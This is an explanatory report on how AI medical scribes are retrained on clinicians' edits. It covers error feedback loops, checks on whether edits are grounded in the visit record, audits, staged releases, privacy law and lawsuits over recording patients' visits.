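New input alone may not be enough, though. In another of He and colleagues' experiments, a model wrote reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays, and each new generation of the model learned from the previous generation's reports on those images. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. The share that gave false reassurance, by stating that there were no acute findings when there was serious disease, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The images remained just as informative, but the training reports depended on them less and less, so training did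 little to make the model use them.

Some of the paper's figures on this experiment are hard to reconcile. It reports that 95% of the last generation's reports called the image normal and that 95% identified a collapsed lung. A program that counted "no pneumothorax" as a collapsed lung could produce both numbers. The decline in variety is clear, but the exact rates for individual diseases are less reliable.

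Clinicians' corrections can keep signed notes consistent with what happened in the visit. Suppose the recording makes clear whether the doctor gave return precautions, so the model can learn separate shares for visits with and without them. When the doctor gave the advice, 80% of drafts include it. Clinicians never delete the line from those drafts, and they add it to 20% of the drafts that lack it. With *r* = 0 and *a* = 0.2, the formula gives a share of 84% after one round and 93% after five.

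When the doctor did not give the advice, 10% of drafts still contain the line, and clinicians delete it from 40% of those. The share of drafts with this error falls to 6% after one round and below 1% after five. Clinicians miss most of the errors in both groups, but each model is better than the last because every correction makes the notes more accurate.

The result is different for a fact that isn't in the recording. Suppose 10% of patients have a heart murmur that the doctor hears but doesn't mention aloud. Nothing in the recording identifies these patients, so the model writes "murmur" in a random 10% of drafts. Clinicians again delete 40% of the false mentions and fill in 20% of the omissions. Averaged over all patients, *r* is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and *a* is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The share of notes that mention a murmur then falls toward 0.02 / 0.38, or 5.3%, about half the true rate.

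At that point, only 24% of the patients with a murmur have it in their notes, and more than half of the notes that mention one are wrong. If clinicians caught both kinds of error equally often, the share of notes mentioning a murmur would stay at the correct 10%, and a company that checked only that number would miss the many errors in individual notes.

Clinicians' corrections and fresh audio should therefore keep a model from reinforcing its own errors when the recording contains the fact, the model can learn to use it, and edits usually make the note more accurate. These conditions hold for details such as which knee hurts or a drug dose the doctor reads out. They don't hold for findings nobody says aloud, or where edits tend to make notes less accurate, as they may with stigmatizing terms or phrases added for billing. No published experiment appears to have tested this over several rounds,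 with clinicians correcting each model's notes before the next model learns from them.

### When an error becomes its own evidence

Yazdany described a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. She and the patient decided to stop it, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." A doctor might sign such a note without noticing the error.

On the day of the visit, comparing the note with the transcript would reveal the error. Three months later, the patient sees another doctor about a cough, and nobody mentions tacrolimus. A scribe with access to the chart writes that the patient takes it. An automatic check passes the statement as grounded because it matches the chart and nothing in the new transcript contradicts it.

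If the second doctor knows the drug entry is wrong and deletes it, a filter for ungrounded edits may restore it in the training text, because nothing in the model's input supports the deletion. The developer would then train the next model on a false statement that a doctor had already corrected.

Later reviews may not remove the error either. If each doctor caught a third of such errors, about 30% would remain after three reviews. The true share could be higher, because every note that repeats the statement makes it look better confirmed. Even a doctor who catches the error in the latest note usually leaves earlier notes unchanged. Lee's slides trace the same kind of error from the note into the problem list, disease registries and the hospital's analytics.

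Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that researchers should measure safety after a clinician signs the note, when other people and programs copy, summarize and code it. Most evaluations measure only the quality of the first draft, so they can't detect errors that multiply afterwards.

Official guidance relies heavily on the clinician's signature. *Regulating the drafting fiction* analyzed 74 documents and found a central idea that AI text remains provisional until a clinician authenticates it. The paper calls this idea useful but fragile, because the guidance often requires clinicians to check the text without defining what checking involves or providing time for it. In the tacrolimus example, once the clinician signs the note, a mistake that a transcript could have exposed becomes a source for later drafts.

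Many patients can now read their notes, so they might notice that their chart lists a drug they have stopped. But *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* warns that they may have no timely and authoritative way to get such errors corrected.

The record loop affects only software that reads earlier notes, so the risk may currently be greater with tools that summarize charts than with AI scribes. A scribe with access to the chart would not have to guess blood results, but it would also be exposed to whatever earlier clinicians missed.

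### Marking what the AI wrote

All three loops are harder to study or interrupt if nobody can tell which words came from a model. *Tracing the Pen* (Nargesi and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, April 2026) is a perspective article that reviews methods for keeping AI text traceable in health records but doesn't test any of them. *The charting front just got louder* (2026), a summary of the article, describes four of these methods.

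| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The note or message states that AI helped write it | It doesn't show which sentences |
| Tagging | The record system labels AI text, as some already label copied text | Vendors have to build it, and the label can get lost when someone copies the text elsewhere |
| Watermarking | The model favors certain words in a pattern that a program can recognize | Editing can weaken the pattern |
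| Detection | A program guesses from the text whether AI wrote it | Paraphrasing and editing can mislead it |

Tagging looks like the most practical option for scribes. The software can record which words it wrote when it inserts the draft, so there is little reason to guess later. A developer could use the tags to separate the model's wording from the clinician's, or to find notes that someone wrote without a draft. In the tacrolimus case, software could also trace the statement repeated in four notes back to one AI sentence and count the four as one source.

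Tags are less useful for identifying who made each decision. If a doctor changes "Continue tacrolimus" to "Stop tacrolimus", the drug's name keeps its AI label even though the doctor made the whole decision. The doctor's own text isn't fully independent of the AI, because the doctor wrote it in response to the AI's draft.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, argues that an AI label shows where a text came from but provides little evidence of its accuracy. It also recommends preserving corrections, withdrawn claims and the reasons for changes. If the chart kept the second doctor's deletion with the reason "stopped in March because of side effects", later software could weigh that record against the old note.

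He and colleagues want persistent tags and a required minimum of verified human-written text in every round of retraining. That text may become scarce as more clinicians switch to scribes, and those who keep writing their own notes may be unusual in their specialty or habits. Hospitals have plenty of notes from before scribes arrived, but those notes include years of copied text and contain nothing about drugs approved since.

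## How can a pipeline be built so that it learns from the right edits?

A developer who wants to retrain a scribe on clinicians' edits has to decide what to record, which edits to use, what to do with the others, and how to tell whether the new model is better. Researchers have tested parts of such a pipeline, mostly on simulated edits, but nobody appears to have published a test of a whole one.

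### Recording the texts and some of the reasons

The developer needs the draft, the signed note and the exact input the model received, including its instructions and anything it read from the chart. Without the input, nobody can tell whether a doctor who changed "right" to "left" was correcting an error by the model or one in the transcript. The log should also show which version of the model wrote the draft and whether the clinician put the draft into the record. The Swedish provider lacked that last detail, so it couldn't tell approved drafts from discarded ones.

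Collecting the transcript, the uncorrected draft and the corrected note is feasible. Researchers at St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne gathered all three from 28 days of visits in 2025 for *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*. The scribe software stored the transcript and the draft, while the hospital's record system stored the corrected note. A vendor that wants all three therefore needs the hospital's cooperation, and both have to protect a larger store of private conversations.

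Record systems also timestamp test results. If a creatinine result arrived after the visit but before the doctor signed the note, software could link it to their edit without asking anyone. It can't do that for a murmur the doctor heard or a conversation in the corridor.

After clinicians sign a note, the software could occasionally show them one of those edits and ask why they made it, with a menu of answers. The menu could start with the four intentions in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*: making the note more accurate, making it more precise for the specialty, meeting coding or legal standards, and making it more professional or shorter. It would need a fifth answer for facts the clinician learned outside the recorded conversation.

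Asking doctors to explain every edit would use up much of the time the scribe saves. If the software asked about one edit in 2% of notes, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would see the question about twice a week. With 400 answers, the developer could estimate how common each reason is to within about five percentage points. The software has to pick the notes at random, because voluntary feedback comes from a few enthusiasts, as the San Francisco comments showed. Some doctors may not want to tell an employer that they edited a note for billing reasons, so the answers would probably understate how common that reason is. This idea also seems to be untested.

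### Checking each edit against the input

The next step is to split each pair into atomic edits and check whether the input supports each one. Jeong and colleagues' tagger judged support correctly for 75% to 80% of edits. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 clinical edits are unsupported and that a tagger is right 78% of the time about both kinds. It would remove 234 unsupported edits and miss 66, but it would also remove 154 of the 700 supported edits, or 22% of the useful corrections. Unsupported edits would then make up 11% of the 612 that remain, down from 30%.

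VeriFact, the automatic checker that Chung and colleagues built and tested against their clinicians' labels, shows how such a check can work:

1. A language model splits the text into single claims, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock."
2. It splits the patient's other notes in the same way, and the program stores the results as facts in a searchable database.
3. For each claim, the program retrieves the most relevant facts, along with their dates and the kind of note they came from.
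4. The language model compares the claim with those facts, labels it supported, not supported or not addressed, and gives a reason.

In the septic shock example, VeriFact labeled the claim "not supported" because the nursing notes recorded that staff had intubated the patient for a procedure. A scribe developer could run the same steps with the visit transcript as the source.

Splitting text into single claims matters more for doctors' writing than for a model's. In the summaries doctors wrote, 19.8% of sentences were not statements anyone could judge true or false, often because they were vague or incomplete. After the language model rewrote the summaries as single claims, the share was 0.4%.

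VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, while the highest agreement among the clinicians themselves was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is therefore better at judging the statements than the average clinician, but the first figure measures agreement with a combined verdict and the second measures agreement between individuals. If two equally accurate clinicians err independently and agree on 88.5% of yes-or-no questions, each would be right about 94% of the time, slightly more often than VeriFact.

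A checker can also reach high agreement easily when most statements are true. In the paper's sample summary, VeriFact found 27 of 30 claims supported, so a program that approved everything would have agreed with it on 90% of them. The developer needs to know how many unsupported claims a checker catches. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), the public version of the labeled statements, lets anyone measure that, though on hospital summaries rather than visit notes.

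### When the checker shares the drafter's mistakes

The same model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote VeriFact's test summaries, split them into claims and judged them, with different instructions for each job. Instructions can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. Suppose a cardiologist says "MS", meaning mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and the drafting model writes "multiple sclerosis". If the checker misreads the abbreviation the same way, it will approve the draft and flag the cardiologist's correction.

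Overall agreement with experts can hide this problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafted statements are wrong. A checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the drafter's might miss five of them, while one that tends to make the same mistakes might miss 30. If neither flags a correct statement, they agree with the experts on 99.5% and 97.0% of statements. Both rates are high, but the second checker misses six times as many errors.

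A model from another company may help as a checker, although models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. *DOSSIER Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records While Preserving Patient Privacy* describes a system in which a language model turns each claim into a database query without seeing the patient's record, and a program runs the query. A doctor can then look at the rows it returns. This can check a creatinine value or a prescription, but not what a patient said about a knee.

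Using a different checker doesn't help when the source itself is wrong. If speech recognition transcribed "left" as "right", every program that relies on the transcript will label the doctor's correction ungrounded, and a filter that reverses such edits will restore the wrong knee to the note. A second speech recognition program could transcribe the audio again for the passages that clinicians changed. VeriFact treats the patient's record as true, so it would miss an old mistake there, like the one about tacrolimus.

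### What to do with an edit the input doesn't support

After the checks, some edits will have no support in the input, like the one the doctor made because of the late creatinine result:

> Pt has had left knee pain for three weeks and will take acetaminophen twice daily because creatinine is high.

The developer can reverse that edit, as Jeong and colleagues did. Of the options here, only this one has published results on clinical edit pairs, and it largely stopped the loss of accuracy. But reversing an edit restores the model's own words, so if the doctor rejected them for a good reason, as in the tacrolimus case, training teaches the model to repeat them.

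A rule that restores the draft's wording only if the input supports it would limit the damage. "Ibuprofen" passes because the doctor said it during the visit. "Continue tacrolimus" would also pass if the old note were the only source, so the rule depends on what the checker accepts as evidence.

Another option is to keep the signed text but leave the unsupported words out of the loss:

> masked loss = − Σ mₜ · log P(Sₜ | x, S₁ … Sₜ₋₁)

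This is the formula for supervised fine-tuning with an added factor, mₜ, which is 0 for words the developer wants to ignore and 1 for all others. In the knee sentence, "acetaminophen", "because", "creatinine", "is" and "high" get a 0, and the model learns from the other 14 words. Masking doesn't reward the invented result or restore the draft. It also doesn't teach the model what belongs in that place, so any tendency to guess there remains.

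Masking doesn't work for deletions. If the doctor deletes a true sentence for a reason that isn't in the input, the signed note has no words there to mask, so the model learns to omit such sentences. To prevent this, the developer would have to drop the whole passage from training.

When the missing fact is stored electronically, the developer can add it to the input. If the input includes the creatinine result, the model can learn to connect high values with the choice of painkiller. The result must be available when the scribe is in use as well as during training. A result that arrives after the draft is finished can help only if the software updates the draft. Access to the chart also exposes the model to old errors, and connecting the systems costs money. For findings that only the doctor knows, the software could let the doctor dictate a short addition after the patient has left and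 treat it as part of the input.

The last option is to teach the model to leave a blank, such as "Creatinine: [enter result if available]". In the earlier example of 1,000 knee visits, where the model learned to guess creatinine values, the developer could replace the results in the signed notes with blanks before training. The model would then write about 300 blanks instead of values. Doctors would have to delete around 210 of these because the patients had no result. Another 210 patients would have a result but no blank for it in their notes. These errors are a nuisance, but far less dangerous than the original 266 false entries.

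Blanks work best for details that a note always needs, such as the dose of a new drug. The software can block filing until the doctor has dealt with every blank. But filling a blank counts as an edit. A developer who also trains the model to reduce edit distance has to exclude these edits from the count, or the model will learn to go back to guessing.

The best option depends on the edit. Adding the source makes sense if the model can have it in time, and leaving a blank makes sense if the note needs the fact. Masking is safer for most other additions, and reversal makes sense where the input clearly supports the draft. Only reversal has had a test of this kind, and that test was simulated, so a developer should compare the options before relying on any of them.

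### Limiting the influence of each clinician

To stop a few heavy editors from setting the style for everyone, the developer can cap how much each clinician contributes:

> weight = the smaller of 1 and (cap / the clinician's total)

A pipeline can cap each clinician's influence by limiting either the total number of words the clinician changed or the sum of the losses on the clinician's notes. Capping the number of notes is not enough, because one rewritten note can have as much influence as 19 lightly edited ones.

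In the example based on Cho and colleagues' figures, 28 heavy editors accounted for 56% of the removed lay terms. Capping each clinician's contribution at 3,300 terms, twice what a clinician in the largest group removed, gives each heavy editor's changes a weight of about 0.25 and reduces the heavy editors' share to 24%. A cap of 1,650 reduces it to 14%, the same as their share of the clinicians who made changes.

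Some people edit heavily for good reasons, like the hand surgeon who adds measurements for each finger. Applying the cap within each specialty would keep one surgeon's edits from outweighing those of other surgeons, without letting the far more numerous internists outweigh them all. The cap still reduces the weight of corrections about rare diseases if most of those corrections come from one specialist. It also doesn't reduce the influence of habits that most clinicians share, such as adding a phrase that the billing department asks everyone to include.

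In DPO, a cap doesn't solve the problem of the five doctors who always write "Pt", because the other 95 leave no edits to weigh against theirs. But the developer can still find from the log that 100 doctors saw "The patient" and only five changed it, and could then keep that change out of the shared model and store it in the five doctors' profiles. A rule might let a wording change into the shared model only if at least half of the clinicians who see the original wording change it. The rule would have to exempt factual corrections, which may be rare and still right.

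The training data can also include older notes that people wrote without an AI draft, which counters both forgetting and the drift toward the model's own style. When Yao and colleagues tested this "replay" on real edits, it helped more than their change of training method. However, someone has to keep collecting notes written without AI drafts as medicine changes.

### Auditing signed notes

All the safeguards so far start from a clinician's edit. To find errors that clinicians overlook, someone else has to compare signed notes, including unedited ones, with the recordings.

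Suppose that reviewers check 200 notes chosen at random and find no serious error. The true rate could still be above zero, because a random sample can miss rare errors. The highest rate *p* that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one at which 200 clean notes in a row would have a probability of 5%:

> (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.5%

If a review finds no serious errors, dividing three by the number of notes reviewed gives roughly the upper 95% confidence limit on the serious error rate. In a hospital that files 100,000 AI-drafted notes a year, a limit of 1.5% would allow up to about 1,500 notes with a serious error.

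| Notes checked | Serious errors found | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 200 | 3 | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

These limits assume that the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only a third, about the rate in Biro's experiment with patient messages, the limit for 200 clean notes rises from 1.5% to 4.5%. The developer can estimate the reviewers' catch rate by mixing in practice notes with known errors. Reviewers should also check important details against the recording, since the transcript may contain the same mistake as the note.

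A random sample may include too few unedited notes. In Taylor's pilot at Davis, 14.9% of the notes had no edits, so a sample of 200 notes from that hospital would include only about 30 of them. Even if reviewers found no errors in those 30, the error rate among unedited notes could still be up to 9.5%. Separate samples of edited and unedited notes are better. Reviewers can also check notes that an automatic checker flags, but they should leave those out of the error rate, which would otherwise look too high.

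Audits are time-consuming. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, or 15 hours for 200 notes. In Chung's study, clinicians checked single statements against hospital records and took about 2.4 minutes per judgment. At that pace, one reviewer would need about 240 hours to check 200 notes with 30 statements each. Checking the notes against visit transcripts would probably take between 15 and 240 hours, since a transcript is much shorter than a hospital chart.

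Better review at signing would reduce the number of errors that reach an audit. Nawab (2026), in *VERIFY*, proposes a six-item check for physicians to complete before signing, with errors sorted into four levels of risk. The preprint reports no trial of the checklist. Even a good checklist adds time to every note, while an audit covers only a sample.

### Testing on notes written without AI

The old model's drafts have already shaped recent signed notes, which makes those notes a biased test of a new model. A held-out set, which the developer never uses for training, should therefore contain notes that clinicians wrote without seeing a draft.

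A study of scribes in the US Veterans Health Administration suggests one way to make such a test set. HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports that Ashok Reddy and colleagues had 11 AI scribes and 18 people write notes on five standardized primary care cases, and that 30 raters gave the people's notes higher scores. In a standardized case, the developer knows what happened and can include deliberate difficulties, such as a spouse who mentions a transplant, an examination that the doctor performs in silence, or a drug that the patient has stopped taking. However, five cases can't cover 50 specialties, and the set loses its value if engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes.

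CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, from a coalition that writes guidance for health AI, recommends a local baseline for judging the length of notes, because no accepted limit exists:

> length change = (words in the AI note − words in the physician's note) / words in the physician's note

CHAI allows either notes that clinicians wrote themselves or finalized notes as the baseline. After several rounds of retraining, finalized notes are a poor choice. If each version writes 5% more than the signed notes from the version before, and clinicians leave the extra text in, every comparison shows only a 5% increase, but after ten versions the notes are 63% longer. Comparing each version with a fixed set of notes written without AI would reveal the growth.

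The developer should score how well a generated note agrees with clinicians' notes separately from how well the input supports it. Jeong and colleagues recommend counting a gain in agreement only if support has not declined. The developer should also track the number of unsupported statements per note, not just their share.

### Comparing the new model with the old

Fewer clinician edits are not enough to show that a new model writes better drafts, though many companies would look at that first. In *Evaluating hospital course summarization*, a study at NYU Langone Health in New York, 10 resident physicians edited hospital summaries without knowing whether a physician or a language model in the health record had written them. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the residents changed a smaller share of the AI summaries, but senior physicians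 found more inaccuracies in them. Becker's links this to trust in polished AI output. Since the residents didn't know which summaries were AI-written, the polish itself is the more likely cause. A new model that writes more smoothly could likewise receive fewer edits even if its drafts are less accurate.

Measuring edits in several ways helps. *A Framework to Monitor Editing of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Documentation* (Garcia-Agundez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. According to Jeong and colleagues, the framework tracks lexical, semantic and clinical edit distance. Broadly, a lexical distance counts changes in wording, a semantic distance compares the meaning of whole passages, and a clinical distance measures changes in medical content. Turning a paragraph into bullet points should raise only the lexical distance. Changing "right knee" to "left knee" hardly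 affects the lexical or semantic distance, and it affects the clinical distance only if that measure includes the side of the body.

Yazdany's workshop slides show the group's data on editing over time separately for the history and for the assessment and plan. This is useful because clinicians may come to trust a scribe with the history and still rewrite its reasoning. But a decline in edits can mean better drafts or less careful reading. A new model version may be the cause if the decline follows its release, but if edits fall for months while the model stays the same, the clinicians' behavior has probably changed.

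UCSF also collects other measures on a platform called IMPACC (Impact Monitoring Platform for AI in Clinical Care), including workload, automation bias, the loss of clinical skills, and the experiences of staff and patients. UCSF's *Overview of Approach* explains that staff reviewed the literature for possible measures and then agreed by consensus on a feasible set, with the AI scribe as the first test. Measures only help if someone acts on them, and Lee complains of dashboards that no one has the staff to act on.

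The fairest way to compare the two models is to have both draft notes from the same recordings, with reviewers who don't know which model wrote which. He and colleagues did not tell their physicians which generation of the model had written each note, and they recorded the share of characters changed, the share of the AI text that was kept, the number of word corrections, and the editing time. None of these measures counts serious errors, so the reviewers would have to mark those as well.

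Confirming that a new model makes fewer rare errors takes many notes. In the Davis pilot, 5.3% of drafts had a serious error. If a new model halved that rate, a developer would need about 850 drafts from each model, with every draft from a different visit, to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. Having both models draft from the same recordings may reduce the number somewhat.

### Releasing the model and taking it back

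Some problems appear only in daily use, so a developer can give the new model to a small group of clinicians first. The group should include clinicians from several specialties and some who are new to the scribe, because volunteers who like the software may not be typical users.

It helps to decide in advance which audit result would stop the release. Suppose 1% of signed notes had a serious error under the old model. The developer audits 200 notes from the new one and withdraws it if reviewers find five or more with a serious error. If the new model has the same error rate, the developer would withdraw it unnecessarily about one time in 20. If the rate has tripled to 3%, the developer would withdraw it about seven times in ten. A larger audit would make both unnecessary withdrawals and missed problems less likely, but early users would wait longer or spend longer using a bad model.

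To return to an earlier model, the company has to keep that model together with its instructions and settings. Hospitals may also have to keep other software compatible with it. Switching models doesn't correct the notes that clinicians have already signed. If the log records which version drafted each note, staff can find the notes drafted by the faulty version, check the ones most likely to contain the error, and keep them out of the next training set.

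Monitoring must continue after that. Sorin and Klang propose tracking errors from the visit through the draft and signed note into later notes, referrals, orders and registries, and recording whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected care. Later corrections would be especially useful for a training pipeline. If a doctor writes in June that the patient stopped tacrolimus in March, the developer can find the faulty March note and fix it before the next model learns from it. Tracking errors this way requires long-term access to patients' records, which vendors may not have.

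Few of these safeguards have been tried on real clinician edits. "Partly" in the table means that researchers used real edits or notes but did not test whether the safeguard improves a retrained model.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Tested on real clinician edits? |
|---|---|---|
| Store the input, draft and signed note | Nobody can tell what the model knew or which draft the clinician corrected | Partly. The Melbourne study collected all three |
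| Ask for reasons on a random sample | Billing, legal caution and outside knowledge look like ordinary corrections | No. Researchers have only interviewed clinicians |
| Check each edit against the input | The model learns to invent facts | Partly. Jeong's team tagged 30,000 real notes but trained on simulated edits |
| Reverse unsupported edits | The model learns to invent facts | No. Simulated edits only |
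| Mask the edit, add the source or leave a blank | The model learns to invent facts, or reversal restores an error | No |
| Use a checker that differs from the drafter | Both programs make the same mistake | No |
| Cap each clinician's weight | A few heavy editors set the style | No |
| Mix in notes written without a draft | The model forgets older material or drifts toward its own style | Yes, by Yao's team, with 70 edited notes and small models |
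| Audit random notes, including unedited ones | Clinicians overlook errors | Partly. Physicians at Davis rated drafts of their own visits |
| Test on notes written without AI | Old drafts shape the standard for new ones | No. Reddy's cases compared scribes without retraining them |
| Score support and agreement separately | A better match with signed notes hides invented facts | No. Simulated edits only |
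| Compare versions blind, release in stages and keep the old model | A worse model reaches every clinician | No published results. Abridge describes blind comparisons and staged releases |

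## Who may use the edits, and who checks the updated model?

A pipeline that learns from edits stores records of private conversations and keeps changing the software that drafts medical notes. US privacy law limits what a vendor may do with those records, but most of the limits no longer apply once the vendor has removed the information that identifies patients. A vendor doesn't need approval from a US agency to release a new version of an ordinary AI scribe. Britain and the European Union may regulate a scribe as a medical device, but often without an outside check of each update.

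### What a vendor may do with patients' notes

The main US law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule applies to hospitals, clinics and insurers, and to their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them. A scribe vendor is normally a business associate, so it needs a written contract with the hospital and may use identifiable data only in ways that both the contract and the rule allow.

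The vendor may use patient data to draft the hospital's notes. It can also use the data to check and improve the drafts for that hospital, because the rule lets hospitals use patient data to improve the quality of their own care. Training a model that the vendor also sells to other hospitals is harder to justify. A vendor might argue that this is part of its own "proper management and administration", for which the rule allows some use of patient data, but that phrase doesn't mention training or product development.

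The Privacy Rule doesn't apply to de-identified data, so the vendor can train on it without asking patients. The rule allows two ways to de-identify data. The vendor can remove 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, voice prints and all dates more exact than the year, as long as it doesn't know that what remains could identify someone. Or an expert in statistics can examine the data and document that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The vendor can use either method only if its contract with the hospital permits it to de-identify the data.

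### Why notes and recordings are hard to de-identify

A patient's name can appear anywhere in a note or transcript, so a program has to find it before removing it, whereas in a database the program can delete the name column. Suppose the program finds 99% of identifiers and misses the rest at random. A note with 10 identifiers then has a 9.6% chance of keeping at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and a transcript with 30 has a 26% chance.

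Ordinary facts can also identify a patient. A note about a lighthouse keeper who lost two fingers in a winch may contain no name, date or identifying number, but people in the nearest town would know who it was.

Recordings are even harder to anonymize, because the patient's voice remains after the names are deleted. Software can disguise the voice, but it may also distort the sounds a speech recognition model would learn from. A vendor that keeps only transcripts avoids this problem but can no longer check them against the recording, for example to confirm whether the patient said "left" or "right".

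De-identification can also damage the edits. If a doctor changes the date of an operation from March 3 to March 13 and a program deletes both dates, the sentence looks as though the doctor approved it unchanged. If the program replaces each date with a random one, a date the doctor left alone can look like a correction. Moving all of a patient's dates by the same number of days avoids both problems. It also preserves the order of events, so a developer can still see that the creatinine result arrived after the visit. But a vendor would generally need the expert's approval to keep the shifted dates, because the data would still contain dates.

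### What patients and clinicians are told

KFF Health News reports that clinicians commonly accept spoken consent before turning on a scribe, and that legal requirements vary by state. Its reporter Darius Tahir said that companies may use data from an appointment to improve their software without informing the patient. A patient who asks about this may not get a clear answer. PYMNTS reports that HIPAA has no specific rule on notifying patients about scribes.

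Two states passed laws on this in 2026. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 649* (2026) requires health professionals to tell patients aloud before recording any part of a visit for AI transcription. The original version, *House Bill No. 475* (2026), would have required the patient's consent and an option to refuse, but legislators reduced this to disclosure. A licensing board can discipline a professional who doesn't comply. Patients can sue only over gross negligence or willful misconduct. The law took effect on August 1, according to the legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026).

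Rhode Island's law also requires notice and obliges providers to "review the AI-generated documentation for accuracy after the visit", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026). That article gives June 16 as the effective date, while Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) gives June 22. Senator Pamela Lauria, a sponsor, said in Rhode Island General Assembly's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026) that patients will be able to opt out, but the law's operative sentence doesn't include that right.

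The duty to review turns a professional expectation into a legal one, but it doesn't define an adequate review. Physicians in Biro's experiment missed the errors in two thirds of faulty drafts, yet they could have satisfied a rule that requires only a review.

Neither state restricts what a vendor does with the recording or the edits afterward. Rhode Island's definition of AI includes "reinforcement learning from human feedback", a way of training models on people's judgments, but providers don't have to tell patients whether anyone will train a model on their visits.

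These laws also do not require anyone to tell clinicians what happens to their edits. HIPAA protects patients, so it offers doctors little protection against an employer or vendor who studies their habits. An edit log can show who rewrites every draft, who signs without changes and who adds phrases that support a higher bill. Many hospitals may not have decided how to handle this. PYMNTS reports that nearly half of the physicians in the Doximity survey said their institution's AI policies were "still evolving".

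### Lawsuits over recording and training

Patients have sued several US health systems over their use of Abridge's scribe. The first complaints were mainly about recording. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) describes a proposed class action in San Diego. The plaintiffs claim that Sharp recorded visits without telling patients and that its records falsely stated they had consented.

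A false consent statement would also be bad training data. If doctors ask for consent before they start the recorder, the transcript doesn't include the patient's answer, so a model could learn to add the statement whether or not the patient agreed, as with the creatinine result.

Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed in federal court in California on April 8, brings similar claims against Sutter Health and MemorialCare. It alleges that people outside the hospital may gain access to recordings for purposes that include "model improvement". The plaintiffs allege this "upon information and belief", which means they don't claim direct knowledge of it. California's recording law allows damages of $5,000 per violation. If each recording counted as one violation, 10,000 unlawful recordings could cost a hospital $50 million.

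Two complaints from November 2026 focus more directly on the vendor's use of the data. *Highmark Health Network Hit With Suit Over AI Recording Use* (Ferrarin, 2026) reports on one filed in Pennsylvania state court against Allegheny Health Network and its parent. The patients had been told about an AI tool. According to National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room*, the complaint alleges that they were not told that the conversations would go to Abridge or that Abridge could keep them for commercial purposes.

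The other is a federal case in Ohio, filed against Dayton Children's Hospital on November 20. National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* reports an allegation that the vendor used visits to improve its commercial models. The hospital's response is due on December 14, according to K99.1FM's *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026).

These are all allegations, and no court appears to have decided whether a vendor may train a scribe on patients' visits without their consent. The closest ruling concerns Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings and transcribes them. Otter argued that it was an invited participant, so it could not be eavesdropping. In an earlier case, *Graham v. Noom*, a court accepted that a company's software can act as an extension of its customer, who is entitled to record.

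On August 13, 2026, a federal court in California rejected Otter's argument. National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper* explains that the decisive difference was Otter's alleged use of the recordings to train its own models. National Law Review's *When AI Takes Notes* stresses that the court decided only that the case could proceed, not that Otter had broken the law.

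By that reasoning, a scribe vendor that returns a draft and keeps nothing for itself resembles the software in *Noom*, while one that trains a shared model on visits looks more like Otter. A vendor that trains a separate model for one hospital falls somewhere in between. Scribe vendors could point to differences, such as their HIPAA contracts. Other courts have also been less receptive to such claims:

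- In October, a federal judge in California dismissed claims that Google had broken the state's privacy law by training AI through Home Depot's customer service software, Eslinger (2026) reports in *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls*.
- In January, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a dental patient's claim over AI transcription of phone calls, because the transcription was part of the phone company's ordinary business. Thomas (2026), in *When AI Answers The Phone*, reports that the patient filed again in February, this time alleging that the company trains its own models on the calls. The case was continuing in March.

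Patients may also have trouble finding out what a scribe recorded. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge treated exam-room audio as administrative material, like handwritten notes. If other courts agree, a patient who disputes a note may not be able to get the best evidence of what was said.

### When a scribe counts as a medical device

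In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease. A 2016 law excludes software for administrative support and, under certain conditions, software for keeping patient records. Vendors generally consider an AI scribe to be outside device regulation if it only turns a conversation into a draft note. A scribe that also suggests a diagnosis may count as a device, especially if the doctor can't examine the basis for the suggestion. Because device status depends mainly on what the maker intends the software to do, a scribe that has learned to add false blood results to notes doesn't become a device for that reason alone.

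A significant change to AI software that counts as a device normally requires a new FDA review. The maker can avoid repeated reviews by getting a predetermined change control plan approved in advance. Under FDA guidance finalized in December 2024, the plan should describe the changes the maker intends to make, explain how it will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

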